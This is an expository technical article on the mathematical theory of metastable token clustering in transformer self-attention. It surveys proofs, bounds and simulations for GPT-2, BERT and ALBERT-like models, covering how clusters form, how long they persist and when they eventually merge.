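# Metastable clustering across the layers of language models

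## What would make a layer's clusters a metastable state?

A mathematical theory of attention predicts a pattern called metastable clustering inside language models. As a text passes through a model, the vectors that represent its words should quickly gather into a few groups and keep that grouping for a long time before merging into one. Researchers have looked for this pattern in trained models, mostly small and fairly old ones such as GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT.

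### How a transformer moves its tokens

These models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. A vector is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with the same design. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token and has 12 layers, while the largest has 48 layers.

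Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block carries information between tokens. For each token, it computes a score against every token that token can attend to (in GPT-2, only itself and earlier ones), turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, multiplies the tokens' vectors by a learned matrix, and takes their weighted average. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In the version described in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020), it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, replaces negative entries with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

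Neither block overwrites the token's vector. The model adds the block's output to what was already there, which *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) writes, for one common type of transformer, as

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l)),

where l counts the blocks and F stands for whatever the block computes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every token has its own, and the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens in one prompt, at one layer, make up the token cloud.

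The remaining component, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides the results by the entries' standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Without the learned scale and shift, all vectors would leave this step with the same length.

### Depth as time

The update formula looks like one step of a simulation, because the new position is the old position plus a displacement. *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats depth as time and tokens as particles that move under each other's influence. In this view, a real transformer is a rather coarse simulation of a continuous motion, with a time step of 1 per layer.

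The same four authors (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) also put the particles on a sphere in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, reasoning that normalisation fixes the length of each vector and leaves only its direction free to change. Two tokens are then close when their vectors point in similar directions, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In the simplest form of the model, each token drifts towards the others, with the largest weights on those it already resembles. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) studies the same flow for a continuous density of tokens. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) treats depth as time in the activations of actual language models.

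A cluster, in this picture, is a group of tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction and stand apart from the rest.

### Metastability

A ball released near a shallow hollow rolls in within seconds, and after a light tap it rolls back. If a ridge separates this hollow from a much deeper one and the ground keeps trembling, the ball may stay for hours before a tremor carries it over the ridge into the deeper hollow, where it remains. Physicists would call the ball's stay in the shallow hollow metastable because it arrived quickly, returned after small disturbances, stayed far longer than it took to arrive, and eventually left.

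*Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) uses "metastable" for tokens in much the same sense. In one of its simulations, five particles on a circle form two tight groups by about time 9. The groups last until about time 356, roughly forty times as long as they took to form.

The analogy is inexact, because their model has no trembling ground and, when the vectors have three or more dimensions, its only hollow is complete merger (a result they take from earlier proofs). The tokens quickly form well-separated clusters, then move slowly because the slope there is almost flat. After a small disturbance, the grouping recovers but the exact positions may not. A token knocked slightly out of its cluster will return to it, but nothing in the model pushes back a whole cluster that has been shifted a little towards its neighbour.

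### What each claim adds

Someone who reports metastable clusters in a language model may have shown any of three things, and they differ a lot in strength.

The weakest claim is that clusters exist in a single layer. Geshkovski and colleagues give an early example from ALBERT, a compact relative of the language model BERT. They ran one paragraph from a random Wikipedia entry through a trained ALBERT and, for each layer, drew a histogram of the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens. The share of pairs with a similarity near 1 grew all the way to the 24th and last layer, and grew further when they ran the model for 48 layers. This is decent evidence that tokens align in one model on one prompt. It is weaker evidence that they form several clusters, because a single growing cluster would also increase the share of pairs near 1.

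Clusters persist if the same tokens stay together over several consecutive layers. A histogram cannot show this because it does not record which tokens form the pairs. A steady cluster count cannot show it either, since a model might have fifty clusters at layer 10 and fifty at layer 11 with quite different members. A plateau, meaning a run of layers over which some chosen measure stays nearly constant, therefore does not establish that clusters persist unless their membership is also checked.

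Metastable clusters not only persist but also attract tokens, hold them and later let them go. Persistence alone doesn't show that anything holds the tokens in place. A ball on a level table also stays where it is, but if someone pushes it, it doesn't roll back. Clusters in a language model could likewise persist only because later layers barely change the tokens. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) points to findings on the "curse of depth": the deep layers of large language models pass their input through almost unchanged, and engineers can remove some of them with little effect on performance. To find out whether anything holds the clusters together, one has to disturb them and watch what the following layers do.

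A metastable state must also end eventually, which excludes complete collapse. In the idealised model, tokens that all point in one direction stay that way, so they have reached a final state. *Part 1*, a LessWrong post of July 2026 that opens a series of experiments on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT, separately examines whether clusters form, whether they persist and whether the fast and slow time-scales differ. It also reports that its plateau detector counts a collapsed run as a plateau.

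### Changing weights and a short stack

The ball's landscape is fixed, but in most language models each layer has its own learned weights and therefore its own rule of motion. Geshkovski and colleagues hold the weights constant across layers, which they say is for mathematical convenience. They name ALBERT as a real model that fits this assumption, since it applies the same layer repeatedly. BERT and GPT-2 use different weights at each layer.

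A companion post to *Part 1*, *transformers resist their own architecture*, suggests that a GPT-2 with random weights stops short of complete collapse because each layer pulls the tokens towards a different point, whereas a random ALBERT has a single point of attraction and collapses completely. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) argues from a minimal model, in which a single number gives each token's position, that attention which changes over time can produce metastable structure, so changing weights do not rule out metastability.

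Layers with different weights make the word "state" harder to apply. ALBERT repeats one layer, so we can ask whether that layer maintains a given grouping. Clusters in GPT-2 that last from layer 10 to layer 20 have passed through ten different maps, so there is no single map for which they could be a resting state. The nearest workable question seems to be whether tokens that an experimenter displaces at layer 10 return to their groups by layer 20.

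Trained models also have a limited number of layers in which clusters can persist. The five-particle simulation could run to time 356 and beyond, but the largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2022, had 80, as Raschka notes in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper*. The comparison is rough because a unit of time in the idealised model need not match one layer of a trained model. With tens of layers, "long" can only mean long relative to the time the clusters took to form. *Part 1* defines a ratio of this sort, the number of layers for which the clusters last divided by the number they took to form, and treats a value of 3 or more as confirmation. This is demanding for a 12-layer model, whose clusters would have to form by layer 3 and last to the end.

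A model can also reach its last layer before its clusters merge. An observer then sees the clusters form and persist, but can only guess whether they would have merged with more layers. This appears to be the usual case. *Part 1* rarely finds the final merger into one point at normal depth, though it does find it in ALBERT when the experimenter repeats the model's layer far more often than in training.

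### Two clouds of vectors

Everything so far concerns the tokens of a single prompt. Other studies feed the model many prompts, keep only the last token's vector from each, and examine how those vectors are positioned relative to one another. The last token is a natural choice for a model like GPT-2, which uses that token's vector to predict the next word.

Attention acts only within a prompt, so the theory's mutual attraction does not apply to the last tokens of a thousand separate prompts, which never attend to each other. If those tokens do cluster, there must be another reason, such as prompts that end with the same word or call for similar continuations. The two clouds are easy to confuse because both come from the same residual stream and can be measured in the same ways.

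The cloud of tokens within a prompt and the cloud of last tokens across prompts can behave in opposite ways. If all tokens in each of a hundred prompts collapse onto one direction, but that direction differs from prompt to prompt, the last tokens may spread over as many as a hundred directions. Conversely, a hundred last tokens could sit close together while each prompt still contains many separate clusters. A plateau in one kind of cloud is therefore no evidence for a plateau in the other.

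### Where the normalisation sits

The sphere describes some models fairly well, but for others it is a convention. In Post-LN, the original design, the model adds each block's output to the stream and then normalises the sum, so the stream returns to a fixed length each time. Xiong and colleagues describe BERT as Post-LN. For ALBERT, Geshkovski and colleagues checked the learned scaling factors that follow normalisation in the large version they used. These were almost equal (mean 0.44, standard deviation 0.008), so the model's tokens stay close to a sphere.

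The Pre-LN design normalises only the copy of the vector that a block takes as input, so the residual stream can grow as it receives each block's output. Karagodin and colleagues classify GPT-2 and the LLaMA models as Pre-LN. Xiong and colleagues list GPT-2 among the Post-LN models in their introduction, but measured vector lengths are evidence against this. *Peri-LN* (2025) reports that vector length typically stays mostly constant under Post-LN and grows exponentially with depth under Pre-LN. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* documents such exponential growth in the largest GPT-2 over dozens of prompts. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), modern transformers have also replaced Post-LN with other placements of layer normalisation.

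For GPT-2, then, the analyst puts the tokens on a sphere by dividing each vector by its length. *Part 1* does so because every model normalises, but that is true only of the copy each block works from, not of the vector that goes on to the next layer. The choice is still reasonable, because each block receives a normalised input and, as Karagodin and colleagues point out, a last normalisation usually precedes the output, so the model's prediction depends on directions.

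A vector's length affects how fast its direction can turn. An update of length 1 can turn a vector of length 10 by at most about 6 degrees, and a vector of length 100 by about 0.6. In Karagodin and colleagues' equations for Pre-LN, the speed at which a token's direction turns includes a factor of one divided by the length of its vector. In a symmetric case they work out, where all tokens start at right angles to one another, the rate at which the tokens align eventually decays like e^(−2t) under Post-LN but only like 1/t³ under Pre-LN, where t is time. The final approach to a single direction therefore takes much longer under Pre-LN.

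Real GPT-2 models may not slow down in quite this way. For the stream to grow exponentially, later blocks must add larger and larger vectors, which could offset some or all of the slowdown. But if the angles of GPT-2's tokens barely change over a run of layers, the reason might be that the clusters persist or that the vectors are long and hard to turn, and we can't tell which from the angles alone.

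## Why does the theory of attention predict clusters that last and then merge?

The prediction comes from a simplified model in which only attention moves the tokens. When attention concentrates on similar tokens, the pull within a cluster is strong and the pull between clusters is exponentially weaker. Tokens therefore gather into clusters quickly, and the clusters then approach each other very slowly.

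### The equation of motion

In *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski and colleagues build the model by simplifying a transformer layer. A real attention block applies three learned matrices to the tokens. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K determine the score between tokens i and j, which is the inner product of Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ. The value matrix V determines what token j contributes to the average. The model sets all three to the identity matrix at every layer and leaves out the feed-forward blocks.

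Since every vector has length 1, the score between two tokens is now their cosine similarity sᵢⱼ times a constant β. Among n tokens, token i gives token j the weight

wᵢⱼ = e^(βsᵢⱼ) / (e^(βsᵢ₁) + … + e^(βsᵢₙ)),

and its attention output is the weighted average mᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + … + wᵢₙxₙ.

The layer adds mᵢ to xᵢ and rescales the sum to length 1. Whatever part of mᵢ points along xᵢ only lengthens the vector, and the rescaling removes it. If each layer takes a very small step, what remains is

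dxᵢ/dt = mᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, mᵢ⟩xᵢ,

where ⟨xᵢ, mᵢ⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. This is the self-attention model.

The constant β is called the inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. It represents both the typical size of Q and K and the factor by which real transformers scale their scores. At β = 0, all weights are equal and every token drifts towards the common average. In the limit of infinite β, each token gives weight only to itself and stops moving.

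When two tokens are at right angles, each gives the other an attention weight of 1/(1 + e^β), which is 0.27 at β = 1, 0.018 at β = 4, and about two in a billion at β = 20. But when they are only 10 degrees apart, the weight at β = 20 is 0.42.

### The interaction energy

Geshkovski and colleagues track the tokens' progress with a single number, the interaction energy. In the scaling of their later work it is

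E = (1/(2βn²)) × the sum of e^(β(sᵢⱼ − 1)) over all i and j.

A pair of tokens that point the same way adds 1 to the sum, while a pair at right angles adds e^(−β), so E is largest when all tokens point in the same direction.

To see why E can't fall, hold all tokens still except token i. The direction in which it should move to raise E fastest is the sum of all the xⱼ, each multiplied by e^(βsᵢⱼ), minus the part of that sum that points along xᵢ. Attention moves the token in this same direction, because mᵢ is that sum divided by a positive number. Adding up the contributions of all tokens gives

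dE/dt = (1/n²) × the sum over i of Sᵢ |dxᵢ/dt|²,

where Sᵢ is the sum of e^(β(sᵢₖ − 1)) over all k. Nothing on the right can be negative, so E rises until every token is at rest.

This argument depends on the choice of matrices. If V is minus the identity, the tokens repel each other and E falls. The argument extends to symmetric QᵀK with V = QᵀK if the energy uses ⟨Vxᵢ, xⱼ⟩ in place of sᵢⱼ. For other matrices, V can turn the average away from the uphill direction. Training does not enforce any such relation between the matrices, so if the energy fell somewhere in a trained model, that would only show that the model lies outside the theorem's assumptions.

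The energy also explains the final merger. Tokens keep moving uphill in energy, so they must settle in an arrangement where the slope is zero. In three or more dimensions, every such arrangement except complete merger still has a direction that leads uphill, and tokens settle in those other arrangements only from exceptional starting positions. On a circle, the proofs cover only β up to 1 and β above some constant times n².

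The merger may still take a long time. When there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, randomly placed tokens eventually approach their common direction exponentially fast, but the rate shrinks like e^(−β) as β grows. In simulations at large β, Geshkovski and colleagues saw the tokens stay in a few clusters for a while before merging, but could not yet explain why.

### A formation time and an escape time

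The explanation followed in October 2024, in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*. Geshkovski and colleagues prove there that clusters last if the tokens start out in separate groups. To define "separate", choose k directions and draw a cap around each, made up of all directions whose similarity to the centre is at least 1 − ε, for some ε below 1/16. Every token must start in one of these caps. Now enlarge each cap by replacing ε with 2ε, and let α be the highest similarity between any two points in different enlarged caps. The tokens are separated if

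γ = 1 − α − 8ε − (1/β) ln(2n²/ε)

is greater than 0 (and does not shrink to 0 as β grows).

From such a start, there is a formation time T₁ and a later escape time T₂, with

T₁ ≤ 2n e^(8εβ) + e·n·λ·β²/(β − 1),

T₂ ≥ (ε/n) e^((1 − α)β).

Until T₂, every token stays inside its enlarged cap. Between T₁ and T₂, the squared distance between any two tokens in the same cap is at most 2e^(−λβ). Here λ sets how tight the clusters must be to count as formed, and it can be chosen freely up to a limit slightly below 1 − α.

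A positive γ means that the guaranteed stay is longer than the first part of the time allowed for formation, because dividing the bound on T₂ by the first term of the bound on T₁ gives exactly e^(γβ).

### Where the exponential comes from

The bound on the escape time T₂ is the distance a token must move to leave the enlarged cap, divided by its greatest possible speed. This distance is ε, because the token's similarity to the centre must fall from 1 − ε to 1 − 2ε. The token furthest from the centre of its cap can be pulled outwards only by tokens in other caps, since the others in its own cap are at least as close to the centre. Tokens in other caps have scores of at most αβ with it, whereas its score with itself is β, so it gives each of them a weight of at most e^(−(1 − α)β). There are fewer than n of them, so together they can lower its similarity to the centre by at most n e^(−(1 − α)β)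 per unit of time, which is the greatest possible speed.

Clusters last a long time because attention computes its weights by exponentiating similarities, which turns a moderate gap in similarity into a very large gap in weight.

To bound the formation time, let ρ be the lowest similarity between any two tokens in the same cap. The tokens in the cap raise ρ at a rate of at least (2/n)ρ(1 − ρ)e^(−β(1 − ρ)), and the tokens outside it lower ρ at a rate of at most 2n e^(−(1 − α)β). At the start, ρ is at least 1 − 8ε, so the pull within the cap may be weaker by a factor of e^(8εβ) than between tokens that have nearly merged, which gives the first term of the bound on T₁. Once ρ is within 1/β of 1, the remaining gap shrinks by a constant fraction per unit of time, and the second term is the time this gap takes to shrink to e^(−λβ).

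Even at that size, the inward pull exceeds the pull from outside, so the cluster can't widen again while the other clusters stay far away. Geshkovski and colleagues think that their bound on T₁ is too pessimistic and that a better one is possible if, for example, the tokens are evenly spread within each cap.

### A worked example

If five tokens at β = 20 lie in caps with ε = 0.01, and α = 0, then γ is about 0.49, so the tokens are separated, and λ can be anything up to about 0.72. With λ = 0.5, the first term of the formation bound is about 50 and the second about 143, so T₁ is at most about 193. The escape bound is 0.002 × e^20, so T₂ is at least about 970,000. Between T₁ and T₂, the tokens of each cluster lie within about half a degree of one another.

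An enlarged cap reaches 11.5 degrees from its centre, so α = 0 requires centres about 113 degrees apart. At most three directions can all be that far from one another, however many dimensions there are, so this example can't be extended to more than three caps.

Suppose instead that the centres are at right angles, which allows as many clusters as there are dimensions. Then α rises to 0.39 and the guaranteed escape time drops from 970,000 to about 400. The limit on λ falls to 0.33, and with λ = 0.3 the clusters form by time 135. The guaranteed escape time is now only about three times the time allowed for formation.

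The escape time is just as sensitive to β. With α back at 0, halving β to 10 lowers the guaranteed escape time to 44. Longer prompts also require a larger β. With α = 0 and the most favourable ε, five tokens can be separated only if β exceeds about 9, and 500 tokens only if it exceeds about 19. These escape times are all lower bounds, so the clusters may last much longer.

### The simulation and the theorem

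Geshkovski and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the five-particle simulation described earlier, in which the particles start at random positions on a circle and β = 4. A merged pair leaves its cap at about time 356, and the final merger happens later.

Their condition does not cover this run. With n = 5 and β = 4,

γ = 1 − α − 8ε − ¼ ln(50/ε).

The last two terms together subtract at least about 2.09, with the minimum at ε = 1/32. Since no similarity is below −1, γ is at most about 2 − 2.09 = −0.09. It is therefore negative for every allowed ε, even if the two groups sit at opposite ends of the circle.

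So the simulation shows the effect outside the range of the proof. The two bounds are probably loose, because a negative γ only means that they come in the wrong order and does not constrain the actual times. The simulation also suggests that metastability is more common than the theorem can establish, though this is a single run with five particles. Even the final merger is unproven here, as they point out, because β = 4 falls between the two ranges that the proofs for the circle cover.

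### Slow motion on an almost level terrace

The shape of the energy E also explains the result. We can treat E as the height of a landscape in which each point is one arrangement of all the tokens, and the arrangement always moves uphill. Arrangements of tight, distant clusters form an almost level terrace, because moving a whole cluster hardly changes E. Spreading a cluster out lowers E much more, so the ground beside the terrace slopes steeply up to it.

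The mathematicians Otto and Reznikoff had already worked out how a system moves on such a terrace, with the Allen–Cahn equation in mind. In that equation, regions of two phases form quickly, and the walls between them then move slowly. If the slope along the terrace is at most some small number δ and the ground around it is steep enough, the system reaches the terrace in a time that grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, then stays near where it arrived for a time of order 1/δ.

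For the self-attention model, Geshkovski and colleagues find δ = e^(−λβ/2), so the time to reach the terrace is roughly proportional to β, while the time spent there grows exponentially with β. They check the conditions only on the circle and for clusters that are already narrow. Most of the calculation uses a variant of the model that replaces the denominator of the attention weights with a constant.

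### The staircase after the first escape

The drift along the terrace eventually brings two clusters closer together. Their pull on each other then grows exponentially and speeds up their approach, so the merger is short compared with the drift before it.

One exactly solvable case shows how lopsided this is. If n tokens start at right angles to one another, then by symmetry all pairs keep the same similarity c, and Geshkovski and colleagues show that

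dc/dt = 2e^(βc)(1 − c)((n − 1)c + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βc)).

According to this equation, five tokens at β = 20 take about 11 million units of time to nearly merge. They spend almost nine tenths of that time moving from 90 degrees apart to 84, where c reaches 0.1.

With several clusters, the energy should therefore stay level, jump when two of them merge, and level off again. If we multiply E by 2β, so that its maximum is 1, the energy of tight, distant clusters is about the sum of their squared shares of the tokens. For example, if five tokens form clusters of two and three, the energy is about 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and it rises to 1 when the clusters merge. A model that starts with many clusters might pass through several plateaus, each with fewer clusters than the last.

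Geshkovski and colleagues' proof of the staircase covers only a carefully arranged case. The tokens lie on half a circle, with gaps that widen from one to the next (for example, angles in the ratio 2:4:8:16), and β goes to infinity. The proof uses the constant-denominator variant, artificially merges two tokens once they are close enough, and speeds up time during the waits between merges, which would otherwise become infinitely long. The tokens then join a single growing cluster one at a time. For five tokens, the energy rises from 0.2 through 0.28, 0.44 and 0.68 to 1.

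Whether the staircase appears from general starting positions is an open problem. The theorem about T₁ and T₂ doesn't automatically apply again after the first escape, because the remaining clusters may not be separated in the way it requires.

### How many clusters form from a random start?

In a separated start, the tokens are already grouped, so the theorem explains why groups last but not how they form. It also covers the case where each token has its own cap. Randomly placed tokens start this way when there are far more dimensions than tokens, and they then stay where they are for an exponentially long time.

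Bruno and colleagues study how clusters arise when a very large number N of tokens start at random positions on a circle. If the tokens were spread perfectly evenly, they would not move, because the pulls from all sides would cancel. Random positions are always slightly uneven, by an amount of order 1/√N, and attention amplifies this unevenness.

They treat this unevenness as a sum of waves, each with some number k of crests around the circle. While the waves are small, the wave with k crests grows like e^(gₖt), where for the constant-denominator variant

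gₖ = k² Iₖ(β)/β

and Iₖ is a standard function, the modified Bessel function of order k. At β = 5, the growth rates for one, two, three and four crests are about 4.9, 14.0, 18.6 and 16.3. The three-crest wave grows fastest, so three clusters should form. At β = 7, the prediction is four. In simulations with 10,000 tokens, Bruno and colleagues indeed find three clusters at β = 5 and four at β = 7. For large β, the predicted number grows like the square root of β.

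They prove that, as N goes to infinity, the tokens' distribution has almost exactly this number of evenly spaced crests by the time the unevenness reaches a fixed size. They then assume that each crest shrinks to a single point, which they motivate but do not prove. Without this assumption, the clusters still form a repeating pattern, but there may be more of them and they may differ in size.

The limit of infinitely many tokens matters a lot here because the waves grow at similar rates. At β = 5, the rates above imply that by the time the three-crest wave becomes large, it has grown only about N^0.06 times as much as the four-crest wave. That factor is about 1.7 for 10,000 tokens and about 2 for 128,000, the context length that Bruno and colleagues quote for ChatGPT. A single prompt could easily start with a four-crest wave large enough, relative to the three-crest wave, to change the outcome.

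The prediction is also less direct in higher dimensions, where the fastest-growing pattern is a mixture of spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of waves on a circle. This pattern restricts how the clusters can be arranged, but k no longer simply equals the number of clusters.

These clusters last in a weaker sense than those in the theorem about T₁ and T₂. For any fixed length of time after the pattern appears, the tokens stay in it if N is large enough. This is because the equation preserves a perfectly regular pattern, where by symmetry each cluster's neighbours pull on it equally from both sides. The argument does not give an escape time that grows exponentially with β.

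Bruno and colleagues show that the metastable phase, as they define it, lasts for a time of order ln N, but their definition includes the early period when the tokens are still almost evenly spread. In the supporting experiment, they ran 20 simulations for each of several values of N between 1,000 and 16,000, at β = 2, and measured how long the tokens took to depart from an even spread by a fixed amount. The average time grew with ln N. This is good evidence about how long clusters take to appear, but they did not measure how long the clusters last.

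### Model time, layers and real prompts

None of these results converts model time into layers. If one unit of time were one layer, the clusters in the worked example would take at most 193 layers to form, and no token would escape them for at least 970,000 layers.

But the unit of time is partly conventional. The constant-denominator variant runs e^β times faster in one of the two papers by Geshkovski and colleagues than in the other, a factor of nearly half a billion at β = 20. In a trained model, the pace also depends on the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream. The ratio of T₂ to T₁ does not depend on the unit, as long as the pace stays roughly constant across layers.

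The tokens of a real prompt also may not start out separated. The condition depends on β, but a trained model has no single β because each attention head has its own Q and K. In the theoretical model, every token also attends to every other, whereas GPT-2's causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

Geshkovski and colleagues check the condition only for artificial starting positions. Tokens drawn from narrow Gaussian clouds around well-separated centres meet it with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−d) in d dimensions, but these tokens are already in groups. For tokens scattered evenly at random, they prove a probability of at least 1 − 2n²/d^(1/64), where n is the number of tokens. This bound is above zero only if d exceeds (2n²)^64, which has 58 digits even for two tokens. The bound is very loose, because random vectors in a few hundred dimensions are already nearly at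 right angles to one another. However, the words of a real text are not random vectors. On the circle, the probability that random tokens are separated falls exponentially with their number, but simulations show metastable clusters there too. Geshkovski and colleagues suspect that the right condition is for the starting energy to exceed that of randomly scattered tokens by a suitable margin, but they leave this as an open problem.

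## Does the prediction survive random weights, causal masks and feed-forward blocks?

The self-attention model holds constant or leaves out many parts of a working transformer. In simulations, long-lived clusters still appear under a causal mask, but they seem to disappear when every layer has its own random value matrix. There is hardly any theory for feed-forward blocks.

### Tokens that attend only backwards

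*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) adds GPT-2's causal mask to the self-attention model. The interaction-energy argument then fails because token 5 can pull on token 9 but token 9 can't pull back, so the tokens no longer move to increase a single shared energy.

The causal mask, however, makes it easier to prove where the tokens end up. If the value matrix V is the identity, the first token never moves. Only the first token pulls on the second, so the second ends up in the same place. Both pull on the third, so it ends up there too, and so on. Karagodin and colleagues prove that in this case, from almost every start, all tokens converge to the first token's starting direction, whatever Q, K and β are. Their result covers β = 4 on the circle, where no one has yet proved that the tokens merge without the mask.

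The merger can still take a very long time. In one simulation with 200 tokens and β = 64, the tokens started at random positions on a circle and formed seven clusters by time 150. These clusters hardly moved until at least time 500, and later merged one after another.

The same work proposes why some tokens become cluster centres. On the circle, the pull between two tokens at an angle θ is proportional to e^(β(cos θ − 1)) sin θ, up to the attention denominator. The pull peaks near θ = 1/√β, which is about 7 degrees at β = 64, and is about 400 times weaker at four times that angle. A token with no earlier token within about 29 degrees therefore barely moves, and later tokens can gather around it. Karagodin and colleagues call such a token a strong Rényi centre.

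Rényi centres are named after Rényi's parking problem, in which cars arrive one by one at random spots along a kerb and park only if they don't overlap a car already there. Similarly, an ordinary Rényi centre must be far enough from earlier centres, but it may be close to other earlier tokens. In the simulation, the strong centres stayed in place but accounted for only some of the clusters. The ordinary centres accounted for more of them, but they moved, and one disappeared between times 75 and 150.

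Strong centres are mostly early tokens, because a late token rarely has empty space around it. If this carries over to trained models, clusters should tend to form around early tokens in GPT-2 but not in BERT, which has no causal mask.

Metastability remains unproven here. A strong centre provably stays almost still for a time that grows like e^(c²/2), where c is its distance to the nearest earlier token in units of 1/√β. But the guaranteed time is also inversely proportional to the token's position in the prompt, because more tokens can pull on later ones. In the 200-token simulation, a strong centre in tenth place that only just qualifies is guaranteed to stay almost still only until about time 3. Karagodin and colleagues also prove that if the centres are held fixed, every other token ends up next to one of them, but they have no bound on how long this takes. As they point out, the centres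 might drift away before the clusters form.

The number of centres is also a problem, because it grows like β^((d − 1)/2) in d dimensions. On the circle this is √β, the same growth that Bruno and colleagues found. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions it would far exceed the length of any prompt, so every token would be its own centre. Based on simulations, Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that a realistic V first draws the tokens into a subspace with far fewer dimensions, whose dimension should replace d in the formula.

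### Two opposite clusters

If V is not the identity, even a token that attends only to itself moves. If V's eigenvalues are all positive and distinct, V stretches vectors most along one eigenvector, and repeated layers turn the tokens towards this direction or its opposite. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that the tokens then end up in two clusters at opposite points of the sphere under a causal mask.

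*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* proves part of this conjecture for weights that may change with depth but eventually settle. V must be symmetric with fixed eigenvectors, and QᵀK must have a special block form. If all earlier tokens have already converged to the two points, the next token comes arbitrarily close to one of them again and again, except on a single trajectory. This is weaker than convergence. The paper also says that trained models are unlikely to meet its conditions exactly. In its simulation of 5,000 identical attention blocks, 64 tokens in two dimensions gathered at two opposite points. Neither the conjecture nor the partial proof specifies how long intermediate clusters last.

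In the paper's minimal model of changing weights, a token at position x between −1 and 1 moves like a ball on a hill whose summit r(t) is itself moving:

dx/dt = (1 − x²)(x − r(t)).

The ball rolls off a fixed summit to −1 or 1, but the argument is that it may stay trapped in between if the summit moves fast. Substituting x = tanh u gives du/dt = tanh u − r(t), so the gap in u between two nearby balls grows however r moves. A trapped ball would therefore not return after a small push, so this is not a metastable state in the sense of the ball in the hollow.

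### A new random matrix at every layer

An untrained transformer usually starts with different random weights in each layer. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) model this in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* by drawing a new random V for every layer, with entries that average zero. They keep Q and K fixed and leave out the feed-forward blocks. As the number of layers grows and each step shrinks, each token's motion approaches a random walk on the sphere. The tokens' walks are not independent, because each layer multiplies every token's attention average by the same V.

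Fedorov and colleagues prove that two tokens always end up either merged or exactly opposite when QᵀK is the identity. Merging is possible because tokens that nearly coincide have almost identical attention averages, so V pushes both in almost the same way. Most of this push is at right angles to the tokens and lengthens them, so rescaling them to length 1 shrinks the gap between them.

If the tokens are nearly opposite, V pushes them in nearly opposite directions, which tends to keep them opposite. However, each token's average now includes some of the other token, which partly cancels it and shrinks the average by a factor of tanh β. The tokens therefore lengthen less, and the rescaling shrinks any small mismatch less. The random push on the mismatch keeps its full strength, and in many dimensions it tends to make the mismatch larger. At large β, the tokens hardly attend to each other,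 so the cancellation disappears and the mismatch can shrink to zero.

The opposite outcome has a positive probability exactly when

cosh(2β) > d − 2.

In 768 dimensions, this requires β above about 3.7. The tokens merge with positive probability at every β. Without the noise, two exactly opposite tokens would also stay in place, but the slightest mismatch would grow until they merged. Fedorov and colleagues also found lasting opposite pairs at large β in simulations with three or more tokens in four dimensions, but they have no proof for this case.

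They also saw no sign of metastability in the parameter ranges they tried. At large β, where the deterministic model should be slowest, the random one reached its end state much faster. This is likely because a random V pushes a cluster at full strength even if its tokens attend only to one another, so clusters can wander around the sphere until they merge or end up opposite each other.

Trained weights vary across layers but are not independent. As a first step towards modelling them, Fedorov and colleagues study two tokens when V is the identity plus a random multiple of the identity. This multiple changes at each layer and has typical size ε. The tokens merge if ε² is below 2e^(−β) and become opposite if it is above. At β = 4, the threshold for ε is about 0.19. But this result uses the attention variant without a denominator, whose updates can be of order e^β, so a standard model could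 probably withstand more noise than this threshold suggests.

### Clusters that never merge

In *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, Gao, Yang and Chen (2026) conclude the opposite, that clusters may be permanent. They let the numbers of tokens N and dimensions d grow together, with d = N. Each attention score is β√d times the similarity, so it depends on the dimension, as in real transformers. A token can't attend to itself in this model, so a cluster needs at least two tokens.

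The result depends on the overlap gap Δ, which is 1 minus the highest similarity between tokens in different clusters. A token's scores within its own cluster exceed its scores for other clusters by at least β√N Δ, so the attention that leaks out is at most of order

N e^(−β√N Δ).

The exponential shrinks much faster than N grows, so with infinitely many tokens and dimensions, any positive gap reduces the leak to zero and the clusters stop moving. If a cluster is slightly scattered, it contracts again, so these clusters are true attractors.

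True attractors are not metastable, because nothing ever releases the tokens. If we let N go to infinity first and then wait, the clusters last forever. If we keep N finite and wait long enough, they can merge, after a lifetime of roughly

(1/(γN)) e^(β√N Δ),

where γ is the weight of the attention average in each update. Gao and colleagues confirmed this scaling in simulations that started with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens in aligned pairs. So for finite N the clusters are metastable, and the prediction agrees with the one from the self-attention model.

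The formula is very sensitive to the gap. With N = 768, β = 1 and γ = 0.3 (the value used in the simulations), it gives about 18 layers for a gap of 0.3, about 4,500 for a gap of 0.5 and several billion for a gap of 1. These are orders of magnitude, since the formula omits constant factors. Still, clusters with a gap of 0.5 would look permanent in a model with 48 layers.

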